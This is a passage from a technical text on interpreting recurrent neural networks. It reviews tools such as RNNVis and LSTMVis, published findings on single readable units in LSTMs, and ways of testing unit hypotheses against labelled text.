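They also used neighbours to trace a translation error. A German sentence meant that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets, but the network produced "when it gets to the streets", omitting *dunkel* (dark). The encoder's neighbours for *dunkel* were mostly similar uses of the word, so the encoder seemed to be working. The decoder's state after a word also reflects what should come next, so the tool lets the analyst shift the highlighting in the neighbour list one word to the right. With this shift, the neighbours of the states at *gets* and *streets* pointed to *dark*, *darker* or *darkness*, which an analyst looking only at the current words could easily have missed.

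The attention weights also pointed to the right source word, and the network gave *dark* almost the same probability as *to*. The remaining possible cause was the search procedure, which keeps only a few partial translations at each step and had never tried *dark*. When the analyst clicked on *dark* to force the decoder to use it, the rest of the translation came out correctly. The neighbour lists had made faults in the encoder and decoder less likely, but showing that the network could finish the sentence properly required changing the output. This test changed only the choice of word, so it doesn't show which units in the decoder's state made *dark* a likely choice.

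## Summarising hundreds of units at once

An LSTMVis search needs a phrase to start from, and an analyst who has just trained a network may not have one. RNNVis gives an overview instead. It measures how much each word tends to change each unit, groups the words and units, and draws the groups, so the analyst can look for something odd before examining single units.

### The average change at a word

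Ming and colleagues built the overview on the change in the hidden state at each step, Δhₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The state starts at zero, so the last state is the sum of all the changes. If u is the row of output weights for one class, such as "positive review", the score of that class after three words splits into one part per word:

u·h₃ = u·Δh₁ + u·Δh₂ + u·Δh₃

Softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product, so each word multiplies the exponentiated score by its own factor, exp(u·Δhₜ).

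The same word produces different changes in different places, because Δhₜ also depends on the previous state. Ming and colleagues therefore average the change over every occurrence of the word in the recorded text. They call this average the expected response:

s(w) = mean of (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) over all steps t where the word is w

The result has one number for each unit. For an LSTM, RNNVis uses the change in the cell state by default. Here are invented values for one unit at three occurrences each of *awful* and *the*.

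| Word | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| awful | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| awful | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| the | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |

The expected response is −1.50/3 = −0.50 for *awful* and 0.03/3 = 0.01 for *the*. RNNVis describes each unit by the words with the largest expected responses, ignoring the sign, so *awful* could well appear in this unit's description and *the* would not.

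The third *awful* changed the unit by only 0.20 because the unit was already at −0.60, and tanh keeps it above −1. A word that usually comes late in angry reviews may therefore have a weaker average than if it came at the start. For a rare word, the average is also based on very few observations.

The derivation includes the output weights u, but the expected response does not. A large expected response is therefore evidence that a unit varies with a word, but not that the network uses the unit. The derivation itself holds only loosely for cell states, because tanh and the output gate come between the cell state and the softmax.

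### Grouping units and words together

A network with 600 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has six million expected responses, far too many to read. RNNVis treats them as a graph with words on one side and units on the other. Every word is linked to every unit, and each link is weighted by that unit's expected response to that word. RNNVis then groups the words and the units at the same time, a technique known as co-clustering.

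| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| lovely | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| rude | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| great | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

*Awful* and *rude* go with units 1 and 3, while *lovely* and *great* go with units 2 and 4. RNNVis finds such blocks with spectral co-clustering. This algorithm first rescales the rows and columns so that a few very responsive words or units don't dominate. It then computes singular vectors, which are matched pairs of patterns, one across the words and one across the units, that together reproduce as much of the table as possible. Here the first pair reflects only the overall size of the numbers. The second gives *awful*, *rude* and units 1 and 3 one sign, and the remaining words and units the opposite sign. The algorithm uses these patterns as coordinates to place words and units in the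 same space, then sorts them into k groups with a standard method called k-means.

The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm returns k groups whether or not the network is organised that way. For a sentiment network, the expert working with Ming and colleagues asked for two groups because he expected one for positive words and one for negative. Getting two groups is therefore no evidence for his idea, though the words in each group can be.

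RNNVis draws a link between each group of words and each group of units, and the average weight sets its width. In the example, the average from *awful* and *rude* is 0.55 to units 1 and 3, and 0.05 to units 2 and 4. Real responses can be negative, though, so they can cancel in the average. In a small LSTM language model, Ming and colleagues found that units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like *buy* and *sell*, but with opposite signs. If two such units fell into the same group, the display could show a thin link, or none, between that group and the verbs both units respond to. The opposite signs are weak evidence of a difference in meaning, because reversing a unit's sign along with its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same.

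### Memory chips, word clouds and sentence glyphs

Each group of units appears as a "memory chip", a rectangle containing one small square per unit. When the analyst clicks on a word, each square turns orange if its unit's expected response to that word is positive and blue if it is negative. Ming and colleagues report that the display can handle 20 groups and 2,000 units, well beyond the size at which the line plot in LSTMVis becomes hard to read.

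Each group of words appears as a word cloud. Large type marks a word near the centre of its group, not a frequent word as is usual in word clouds. The analyst can also colour words by part of speech, but a word with several possible parts of speech gets only the colour of its most frequent one.

For whole sentences, RNNVis draws a small bar chart, or glyph, at every word, with one bar for each group of units. The part of the bar above the line shows the sum of the group's positive activations divided by the number of units in the group, and the part below shows the same for negative activations. Coloured tips mark what changed at that word. A row of sliders above the bars shows what share of each group's current activation is left over from the previous word. For example, if three units all start at 0.8 and move to 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2, the amounts left over are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, which total 1.4.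 The absolute values of the new activations total 1.7, so the slider is at 82%.

Ming and colleagues call the amount kept "preserved information", but it measures the size of activations. If every unit's activation halved at some step, the amount kept would be half the old total, even though doubling the new values would recover the old ones exactly. The slider would still be at 100%, because everything that remained was there before.

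### Language models under the overview

Ming and colleagues trained five language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They began with an LSTM of 200 units per layer and set the number of groups to ten. One word cloud contained prepositions such as *with*, *for* and *by*, and another contained modal verbs such as *would* and *could*. A third mixed adjectives with determiners and pronouns such as *her* and *its*. The model was trained without part-of-speech labels.

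They attribute these similarities to how the network updates its state, not only to similar word vectors. The display can't establish this, because two words with nearly the same input vector will cause nearly the same change in any given context, however the update works. An analyst would need to compare the word vectors as well.

They also trained LSTMs on about a million words of Shakespeare, expecting old and modern forms such as *hath* and *has* to produce similar responses. Most of the pairs they compared did, but *thou* and *you* did not. An expert in classic literature pointed out that *thou* was singular and often informal, while *you* was plural and polite. The explanation fits, but they looked for it only after seeing the exception.

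The main comparison was between a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, both with two layers of 600 units. The plain network's memory chips had much stronger colours. When both networks read a sentence about a company offering shares, the plain network's glyphs also showed larger changes at each word. Ming and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's "lazy" updating might help it remember over long distances.

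That hypothesis is reasonable, but the display compared the plain network's hidden state with the LSTM's cell state, which has a different range and role. An LSTM can change little in one vector while changing much more in the other. In the earlier quotation example, its cell state changed by −0.01 and −0.02 at the two quoted words, while its hidden state changed by −0.20 and +0.46. Comparing the two networks' hidden states, with each unit's change divided by its usual spread, would be fairer. Even then, small changes wouldn't prove long memory, since a unit whose value never changes stores no information.

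The expert also looked at a gated recurrent unit network, or GRU, and found that its responses resembled the LSTM's more than the plain network's in shape and range. Ming and colleagues suggest this may explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly, but in their own experiment the GRU performed more like the plain network. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word, was 93.5 on the test set for the LSTM, 116.4 for the GRU and 119.9 for the plain network, all of the same size. This mismatch is a good reason not to judge a network's quality by the size of its updates.

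### Missing words in the Yelp reviews

The sentiment case shows the value of overviews better, because the display led the analysts to a fault they could fix. Ming and colleagues took 20,000 Yelp restaurant reviews of under 100 words. They labelled one- and two-star reviews negative and four- and five-star reviews positive, and left out three-star reviews. They used 80% of the reviews for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. A GRU with one layer of 50 units correctly classified 89.5% of the validation reviews and 88.6% of the test reviews.

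With two groups, one word cloud contained *love*, *awesome* and *helpful*, and the other *never* and *not*. The expert also expected strong negative words such as *bad* and *worst*, because they were common, but they did not appear. He suspected that the network handled positive and negative reviews unequally. A look at the code and data then showed about three positive reviews for every negative one.

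Ming and colleagues balanced the data by over-sampling, which normally means repeating examples of the rarer class, and retrained the GRU. *Rude*, *worst* and *bad* now appeared in the negative cloud, and *excellent* and *delicious* in the positive one. Accuracy was 91.52% on the validation set and 91.91% on the test set.

The rise from 88.6% to 91.91% would mean about 66 more correct answers in a test set of 2,000, but only if the test set stayed the same. Ming and colleagues describe "over-sampling to achieve a balanced dataset" but don't specify whether they over-sampled the test reviews too. If they did, the two figures aren't comparable. For example, if the first network got 95% of positive reviews and 69.4% of negative ones right, it would score 88.6% on a test set with three positives per negative, but 82.2% on a balanced set. The real improvement would then be nearly ten points instead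 of three.

The order of over-sampling and splitting also matters. If each negative review was repeated three times before the data was split at random, a negative review in the test set would have a 96% chance of also appearing in the training set. The network could then do well on those reviews by memorising them. Over-sampling only the training set would avoid both problems.

The imbalance is real, and the missing words prompted the expert to look for it. Counting the labels or reporting accuracy separately for each class would have revealed it faster. The display is more useful for faults that nobody has thought to check for. All four experts whom Ming and colleagues later interviewed could tell from the displays which of the two networks performed better.

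### Patterns that averaging removes

An RNNVis overview would barely show the quotation unit from the earlier example, even though the unit tracks quotations perfectly, because its average response to every word is close to zero. Its cell state rises by 0.81 at the opening quotation mark and falls by 0.76 at the closing one. Both marks are the same symbol, so the expected response is (0.81 − 0.76)/2 = 0.025, about the same size as the −0.02 at the word *home*.

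Brackets are easier, since the opening and closing symbols differ. A unit that is at 0.8 inside brackets and 0 outside has an expected response of +0.8 to an opening bracket, −0.8 to a closing one and 0 to everything else. An analyst would learn which symbols change the unit, but not that it holds its value across the words between them, because its response to *the* is zero, the same as that of a unit that never changes.

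Averaging over all opening brackets is even more misleading when the brackets are nested. When Strobelt and colleagues selected a stretch at the fourth and deepest level of their bracket strings, they found several units that seemed to mark that level. If a quarter of the opening brackets led to the fourth level, a unit that rose by 0.8 at those brackets and didn't change at the others would have an expected response of 0.2. In the overview, it would look like a unit that reacts weakly to every opening bracket.

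The effect of an ordinary word can also depend on context. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses an artificial task in which *not* reverses the sentiment of words over the next four steps, and *extremely* strengthens only the next word. In this task, *good* might normally change a unit by +0.5, but by −0.5 after *not*. If one in ten occurrences of *good* follows *not*, the mean change is +0.4, although no single occurrence changes the unit by that amount.

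RNNVis can show some of this in its more detailed views. Ming and colleagues compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in reverse order. At *though*, one group of units moved much further towards negative sentiment in the first sentence than in the second. The researchers concluded that the GRU had learned to treat the word differently depending on context. A simpler possibility is that *though* pulls the state back towards neutral, which would also produce a larger negative change after praise.

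The detail view also plots the spread of a unit's responses to a word, so it would clearly show a quotation mark that sometimes raises a unit and sometimes lowers it. But the clustering uses only the means, so the analyst has to know which unit and word to click on. Averaging the size of the change without its sign would help, because the quotation unit would then score 0.785 for the quotation mark. However, *excellent* and *worst*, which have nearly opposite response patterns in the retrained GRU, could then look alike.

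A network that takes measurements as input instead of words needs a different summary, because the exact same input may never recur. *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for networks that forecast air pollution in Hong Kong. The tool divides each input, such as wind speed, into ranges and compares the full distribution of a unit's values across those ranges, then clusters the units and the inputs. Comparing distributions can preserve a difference in spread that a mean would hide. Shen and colleagues chose this over changing one input at a time, which is slow and unsuitable when inputs are correlated. Correlation is still a problem for their method, because if ozone rises whenever the wind drops, a unit that responds only to wind will seem to respond to ozone as well.

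### Drawing the path of a hidden state

Another kind of overview plots each hidden state as a point and traces how the state changes through a text. In *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021) recorded the hidden state of an LSTM at every word. They placed all the states on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. A line joins the points from one text in order, and each point's colour shows what the network would predict if the text ended there.

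They tested the tool on IMDB film reviews, using an LSTM with 100 units that classified 85% of reviews correctly. The map of the first 100 reviews seemed to show a continuous band from negative to positive predictions. Typical reviews started in a neutral region and soon moved to one end, while mixed reviews went back and forth.

One path jumped to the positive end when the network read the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, although nothing before it suggested praise. Garcia and colleagues took this as an undesirable bias. The colour makes this better evidence than a plot of activations alone, because it shows that the network's output changed at that word. An analyst could test whether the name generally has this effect by inserting it into other reviews and comparing it with other names. In another case, a negative review ended by praising a different film, and the words *academy award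 winner* helped push the final prediction to positive.

Interpreting the running prediction calls for some caution because the task is to classify complete reviews. An extreme output halfway through a sentence may matter little if later words routinely correct it.

Distances on the map are less reliable than colours. Garcia and colleagues found two steps in one review where the jump that looked larger on the map was smaller in the original 100 dimensions, so they added a bar chart of the true distances. t-SNE can also change the gaps between groups, and a different setting or random start can produce a different arrangement of the same states. Even the true distance counts every unit equally, so a large jump may lie mostly in units that barely affect the output.

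With more classes, a flat map may have to distort the states. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises research in which networks that sort text into N classes keep their states near a shape with N − 1 dimensions. Two classes need only a line, which fits on a page. Garcia and colleagues also trained a network on five classes of Reuters news articles, which would need four dimensions. If the five corners of that shape are equally far apart, a flat map can't keep them that way, because at most three points on a plane can be equally far from each other.

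The band in the IMDB map has independent support. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that the fixed points of trained sentiment networks lay approximately along a line. A fixed point is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input is held constant. A word can push the state along the line, and the state then stays near its new position, which lets the network accumulate evidence from many words. Because this analysis uses the update equation, it describes how the network processes a state, not just where the recorded states fell. However, it concerned other networks, and the LSTM in the IMDB example would need its own analysis.

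### When to start from an overview

Strobelt and colleagues found that projections and summary statistics revealed little in large datasets, while Ming and colleagues found readable groups of units and a fault in their training data. The results differ partly because Ming and colleagues' tool, RNNVis, attaches words to its groups of units, whereas a projection shows unlabelled points. Ming and colleagues also tried arranging the units with t-SNE but abandoned it because the links to words became too cluttered. The tasks and network sizes also differed. Ming and colleagues studied sentiment, which depends heavily on individual words, in a Yelp network with only 50 units, while Strobelt and colleagues looked for phrases and nesting in networks with hundreds. Neither team tried both approaches on the same network and question, so we can't tell from their results which is better.

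Projections had not worked for Strobelt and colleagues as a first look at the data, but one gave a clear picture once they had a hypothesis and knew which stretches of text to include and how to colour them. To follow up on the noun-phrase pattern, they projected the on/off patterns of labelled phrases using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

An overview suits an analyst who has no hypothesis yet or who wants to know how individual words affect the state. Starting from a selection is safer for studying something the network must hold over several words, such as an open quotation, because averaging can hide the units involved. The analyst can also plot a group of units from RNNVis over full sentences in LSTMVis to see whether they only react to certain words or keep their values afterwards.

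## What analysts have found in recurrent networks

Most of the single units that analysts have been able to name track something simple, such as whether a quotation is open or the current position in a line. Grammatical patterns are harder to locate and usually involve many units. Nearly all of the published evidence is for co-variation, with some for decodability. The evidence of use concerns whole networks, not the particular units shown in the visualizations.

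### Counters and open-or-closed states

The best-known examples come from LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. Karpathy and colleagues trained some on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others on Linux source code (6.2 million), keeping part of each text for testing. In their coloured passages from the novel, one unit's value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the line ended. Other units turned on inside quotation marks, the brackets after an *if*, or comments and strings in the code. Another became more active as the indentation deepened.

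A slowly falling value works well as a counter. If a unit starts each line with a cell state of 2 and its forget gate stays at 0.98, the cell state falls to about 0.49 after 70 characters, and each value in between corresponds to one position in the line. Lines in this copy of the novel break about every 70 characters, so a network with access to this value could make a good guess about when the next break was due.

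The quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training passed the error signal back only 100 steps, so it could not directly link a closing mark to an opening mark 230 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. That seems likely, since an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. A unit that holds its value by keeping its forget gate close to 1 follows the same rule however long the quotation has lasted.

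The forget gate has to be very close to 1, though. At 0.9, a cell state loses more than half its value in seven steps. To keep half of it for 230 steps, the gate would have to average about 0.997, unless the input gate added to the value along the way. Karpathy and colleagues counted any gate above 0.9 as nearly open. They found several units whose forget gates were above that threshold almost all the time and described them as nearly perfect integrators, meaning that they add up their inputs and erase almost nothing. But a unit whose forget gate stayed at 0.92 would also qualify, and it would forget a quotation within a few words. Karpathy and colleagues also found no unit whose forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no unit responded only to the current input.

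The gate statistics cover every unit, so they avoid the risk of selecting only striking examples, as could happen with the coloured passages. They measure how long units keep their values, but not what those values represent.

The pictures are evidence that a unit's activity varies with a feature of the text in the passages shown. Karpathy and colleagues call the quotation unit reliable but don't count how often it is right across the test text. They tested the network's behaviour separately by comparing the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it and so can't use an opening mark further back. In the novel, they found that the LSTM's biggest advantages were on line breaks, spaces and quotation marks. In the source code, several kinds of closing bracket were among the characters on which it gained most.

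An LSTM could beat a 20-gram model just by making better use of the same 20 characters, since most strings of 20 characters are too rare to learn from individually. For closing braces in the source code, however, the LSTM did only slightly better than the 20-gram model when the matching opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew considerably as the distance increased to about 60 characters and then slowly declined, so it was almost certainly using information from more than 20 characters back.

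It's less clear what information the network used to predict closing braces. Tidy C code reduces the indentation by one level at a closing brace, so a network that stored only the indentation of earlier lines could predict many braces without tracking the opening ones. The line counter's role is also unclear. Karpathy and colleagues note that it seems well suited to predicting line breaks, and the network does predict them well, but other units may do the same job. Testing this would require changing the unit and checking whether the predictions got worse, as researchers later did with units that track grammatical number.

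### Nesting

A network can track an open quotation with an on/off memory, but to track nested brackets it needs a count that goes up and down. Strobelt and colleagues looked for such a count using an artificial language whose strings contain brackets and the digits 0 to 4. Brackets must match, nesting goes at most four levels deep, and every digit equals the nesting level at its position. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol, then plotted its cell states in LSTMVis.

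Strobelt and colleagues selected "( 4", the bracket that opens the fourth level and the digit after it. Several units were on at both symbols and also at other fourth-level stretches nearby, including the longer "( 4 4 4" and an empty pair of brackets. They took this as support for their guess that the units mainly reflect nesting level.

The digits make this harder to interpret because they show the level directly. A unit could turn on when the network reads a 4 and stay on until it reads a different digit. The example below shows how such a unit would differ from one that actually follows the fourth level, using an invented stretch of text that starts at level three.

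| Symbol read | 3 | ( | ) | ( | 4 | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level after reading it | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Last digit read | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unit that follows level four | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Unit that copies a 4 | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on |

Selecting "( 4" here excludes the copying unit because it is off at the opening bracket. The first empty pair of brackets also distinguishes the two units, since the last digit before it was a 3. The last digit before the second empty pair was a 4, so both units are on at its opening bracket and the pair doesn't distinguish them. The empty brackets that Strobelt and colleagues found are therefore evidence against simple copying only if the last digit before them wasn't a 4. An analyst could test for simple copying quickly by collecting empty fourth-level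 brackets where the last digit before them was a 3.

That test would not rule out a more sophisticated shortcut, in which the network takes the last digit and adjusts it for any brackets since. A 3 followed by an opening bracket would give 4. The network would still be counting, but each new digit would correct the count, so it would rarely have to keep the count for long. Long runs of brackets without digits would show how well it counts without these corrections. Analysts could also feed the network a wrong digit, such as a 1 at level three, and see whether the units follow the digit or the brackets. However, the network never saw such strings in training, so it might behave oddly for other reasons.

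The choice of level four is also a problem because it is the deepest level in this language. A unit that marks "four levels open" has exactly the same activations as one that marks "no further opening bracket allowed", and the second would be directly useful for prediction. Only a language with a fifth level could distinguish the two interpretations.

The network needs the nesting level in some form to predict well, since the level determines which digit can come next and whether a bracket can open or close. The network therefore probably uses the level, but the display shows only that several units vary with it. Changing just one of these units might have little effect even if the network relies on the group.

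### Noun phrases and word boundaries

Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units to predict the next word in English text from the Penn Treebank. They selected the phrase *a very marked improvement* and required the selected units to turn off when the network read *improvement*. The matches were all noun phrases. They also selected a stretch of text beginning with *has invited*, without requiring the units to turn off afterwards, and found various verb phrases. In other searches, noun phrases led almost entirely to noun phrases, and the beginnings of verb phrases led mainly to verb phrases.

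The requirement in the first search suggests a narrower description of those units. If they are on during *a very marked* and off at the noun, they may track whether a noun phrase has started but not yet reached its noun. This would help a language model predict that a noun is likely to come soon. In a one-word noun phrase, such as *investors*, no words come before the noun, so such units would stay off. An analyst who looked only at the matches would not see this.

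The searches are evidence that the activity of groups of units varies with the type of phrase, and the follow-up with labelled phrases adds evidence that phrase type can be decoded from that activity. Neither is evidence for a single noun-phrase unit. The patterns found with RNNVis, such as the link between prepositions and certain units, also involved groups of units.

A single unit for word boundaries is better documented. In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) trained an LSTM with one layer of 256 units to predict characters. The training text was 90% of a seven-million-character stretch of Wikipedia, with spaces treated like any other character. One unit tended to peak at the ends of words and, inside longer words, at points where a shorter word could have ended, such as after *according*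 in *accordingly*. These points are often boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez give two reasons to doubt the obvious alternative, that the unit predicts a space. The unit didn't peak at a closing bracket, where a space usually comes next, and its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability the network gave to a space. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) But the low correlation is also a problem for their own explanation. Most English words are followed by a space, so a unit that peaked reliably at word ends should have at least a moderate correlation with the prediction of a space. Perhaps the unit also peaks at many other places, or misses many word ends.

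They also trained a probe to find morpheme boundaries from the states of the whole network. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of real boundaries found, with a maximum of 100. The probe scored 68.9 on boundaries where a word could also have ended, as in *drink+ing*, but only 27.6 on others, such as *dis+like*. It scored 90.9 at the actual ends of words. So the network's states contain far more information about words than about morphemes as such. The probe was an LSTM, so it could have learned some of the task on its own. Its scores also don't show how much the single unit contributes.

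The network's output also provides some evidence. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used a probe on the network to sort made-up words, such as *cosmony* and *underspire*, into nouns, verbs and adjectives, then measured how likely the network was to add each of 19 suffixes. For 11 of the suffixes, the probability was highest after the right type of word, compared with about six expected by chance. The network's predictions thus seem to depend on something like word class. But because the sorting relied on the same network and nobody changed the boundary unit, the experiment can't show whether that unit plays a part.

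Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, trained character-level LSTMs with 1,024 units per layer on English, German and Italian Wikipedia text with all the spaces removed. For each unit, they calculated the correlation between its activation and whether the current character was the last in a word, using 10,000 positions, half of them word endings. They then took the unit with the highest correlation in each network and trained a classifier that used only a single threshold on that unit's value. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the full hidden layer. The accuracies below come from a balanced test on words absent from the classifier's training data, where guessing gives 50%.

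| Language | Highest correlation of one unit | Accuracy from that unit | Accuracy from the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 0.69 | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 0.57 | 75.5% | 82.9% |

These networks never saw a space, so their boundary units can't have been space predictors. The results also go beyond co-variation, because they show how well an analyst can decode word boundaries from one unit. Squaring the correlations shows that word endings account for a third to a half of the variation in the units' activations at these positions. That leaves a lot of room for other influences. (The German unit did slightly better than the full layer, probably because 1,000 training examples are few for a classifier with so many inputs.)

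The errors show some of those other influences. The German unit often marked a boundary after *haupt* ("main"), which begins many compound words. It often missed the boundary inside common pairs such as *bis zu* ("up to") and inside *Los Angeles*. The English unit peaked after *but* in the surname *Buttrich*. Hahn and Baroni conclude that the units follow several kinds of linguistic boundary, including those of morphemes and fixed expressions.

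The units may instead track how uncertain the next character is. Many letters could follow *haupt*, whereas the next letter is easier to predict after *Los*. Tracking this uncertainty would produce many of the same peaks and errors without any representation of words. An analyst could check by measuring how spread out the network's predictions are at each character and comparing the units' activity with both this measure and the word boundaries. The two explanations would be hard to separate fully, because uncertainty about the next letter is a good clue to where words end.

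### Chords and DNA

Single units were easier to interpret in music. Strobelt and colleagues collected 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and trained an LSTM to predict the next chord. Some units turned on at the start of a familiar progression and stayed on until it resolved, or came to a point of rest. They show one unit for each of three progressions, including the I–V–vi–IV sequence in *Don't Stop Believing* and the opening of Pachelbel's Canon. The units stayed on through versions of different lengths, so they weren't simply active for a fixed number of chords.

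The Roman numerals describe chords relative to the key, but the network's input was the chords as written. The progression I–V–vi–IV is C, G, A minor, F in C major and G, D, E minor, C in G major. A unit that followed the progression in only one key could have learned a common string of symbols, whereas following it in every key would require generalising across different strings. The selected examples don't show which happened. They support only the claim that the unit's activation varied with the progression in a few songs. An analyst could learn more by transposing one song into all twelve keys and plotting the same unit's activation for each version.

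Strobelt and colleagues report that the researcher on the DNA project used LSTMVis mainly for debugging. The faults found were a layer with few active units and a misaligned convolutional layer, and identifying them required no guess about what any unit meant. For the first fault, a plot comes close to showing how the network works, because a unit that has the same value at every step of a representative sample can't pass on any information about that sample. It only adds a constant, which the network could store in a bias. A unit whose values are merely small can still pass on information.

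An idle unit isn't necessarily a mistake, since the layer may simply be larger than the task requires. The misaligned layer is a more obvious fault because its output is aligned with the wrong stretch of DNA. The natural test for both is to correct the design, retrain the network and compare its accuracy with the original's, but Strobelt and colleagues give no such comparison.

### How rare readable units are

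Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units they could read in either biological data or text. The exceptions in text tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas. They found more such units in data with regular long-term structure, such as the chords. This may be because a unit is easiest to read when it holds one value over a long stretch with clear boundaries, or because analysts notice such units most easily.

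Estimates from other work depend heavily on what counts as readable. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez looked at the five characters that activated each unit most, along with the text just before them, and judged by eye that about 40 of 256 units, or 16%, had a meaningful pattern. Such a short list can suggest the wrong label. They named one the punctuation unit because all five of its examples ended in a full stop or closing bracket, but all five also had a year, such as *1921* or *1813*, right before the punctuation, so "punctuation after a year" fits at least as well. Three of the five examples for the word-boundary unit were *predictions*, *contributions* and *connections*, so from the list alone an analyst might have called it a unit for words ending in *-ions*. The broader label made sense only after the unit's activations were plotted over running text.

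A stricter rule gives a much lower figure. In an early version of their analysis, Hahn and Baroni required a correlation of at least 0.70 with word boundaries and found no units that qualified. The best German unit reached 0.69. After a reviewer encouraged them to look again, they found "very few units" with a high correlation in each network.

Published examples usually make readable units seem more common than they are. Karpathy and colleagues' best LSTMs had two or three layers of 512 units, so each network had at least 1,024. They show several clearly readable units but don't give a total. If only one unit in a hundred were readable, a network with 1,500 units would still have 15, which is more than enough to fill a figure, and the figure would look the same if half the units were readable.

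Authors also choose which passages to print. A quotation unit that fails on one quotation in three still looks perfect in plenty of passages, and an author naturally prints one of those. Searches that find nothing are less likely to be published. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez acknowledged that they were lucky to have found a network whose behaviour was so readable, and warned that a boundary unit might not exist in every character-level model. Hahn and Baroni later found a boundary unit in each of their three LSTMs and weaker ones in plain recurrent networks, which makes that unit look less like an accident.

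To estimate fairly how common readable units are, an analyst could decide in advance what counts as readable, draw 100 units at random, and report how many pass. Even if few passed, the rest of the network could still contain useful information. In the English LSTM, the best boundary unit gave 77.5% accuracy and the full layer 90.0%, so other units contained boundary information that this one lacked. The count also depends partly on what the analysts thought to look for, because some units may follow properties that nobody has labelled.

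## Testing a pattern against labels, chance and new text

LSTMVis can't confirm or deny a hypothesis, so Strobelt and colleagues followed up on their noun-phrase matches outside the tool, using text in which noun phrases were already labeled. Such text includes the noun phrases where the units stay off, which a list of matches leaves out. But they didn't measure how well the pattern tracks noun phrases or check whether something simpler would explain it.

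### What the projection of phrases shows

The labels came from a shared task, a public competition for programs that divide newspaper text into short phrases. For each labelled phrase, Strobelt and colleagues worked out which units were on throughout, as if an analyst had selected the phrase. With 650 units in a layer, each phrase became a list of 650 ones and zeros. When they plotted these lists using principal component analysis (PCA), most noun phrases fell in one region and most verb phrases in another.

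PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't have produced this separation by fitting them. But the plot has no dividing line and no count of phrases on the wrong side of one. Even an accuracy figure would mean little without a base rate, the share of phrases that are noun phrases. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000) lists 55,081 noun phrases and 21,467 verb phrases in what appears to be the same data. Strobelt and colleagues cite the 2003 task, but the sections of newspaper text they name are those of the 2000 one. Labeling all of these phrases as noun phrases would give an accuracy of 72%. The plot leaves out one-word phrases, so its base rate is probably different.

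Phrase length might explain part of the separation. A unit counts only if it is on at every word, so fewer units tend to count for longer phrases. If verb phrases are shorter on average, their lists will contain more ones, and PCA could easily pick up that difference.

A network that responded only to the current word could still separate many phrases. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz report a baseline that gives each word the phrase label most common for its part of speech and ignores the surrounding words. It found 82.14% of the phrases in the test text, and 72.58% of the phrases it proposed were correct. Running the same projection on the word vectors alone, or on the states of an untrained network, would show how much of the separation the words themselves account for.

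The projection also used all the units in the layer, not just the few that the search had picked out, so it can't show whether those few track noun phrases.

### Fixing the hypothesis first

A better test starts with a written hypothesis that leaves nothing to adjust later. For the invented example of *the old mill*, the hypothesis might be that units 1, 3 and 4 all stay at 0.3 or above throughout noun phrases of two or more words, and do so less often in other phrases. The analyst also writes down what counts as a noun phrase and which result would count against the hypothesis.

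Next, the analyst takes text that played no part in the search, preferably text that the network didn't train on either, labels its phrases without looking at the activations, and only then checks the units.

| | Noun phrase | Other phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three units on throughout | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| At least one unit off | 320 | 440 | 760 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of "on" phrases that are noun phrases, here 180/240, or 75%. Recall is the share of noun phrases where the units are on, here 180/500, or 36%. The base rate, the share of all phrases that are noun phrases, is 50%. So the units vary with noun phrases, but they are off for almost two thirds of them.

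Precision alone favours labels that are too broad, and recall alone favours labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, so the label "animal" gets perfect precision. Every picture of a dog activates the unit, so "dog" gets perfect recall. (They use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

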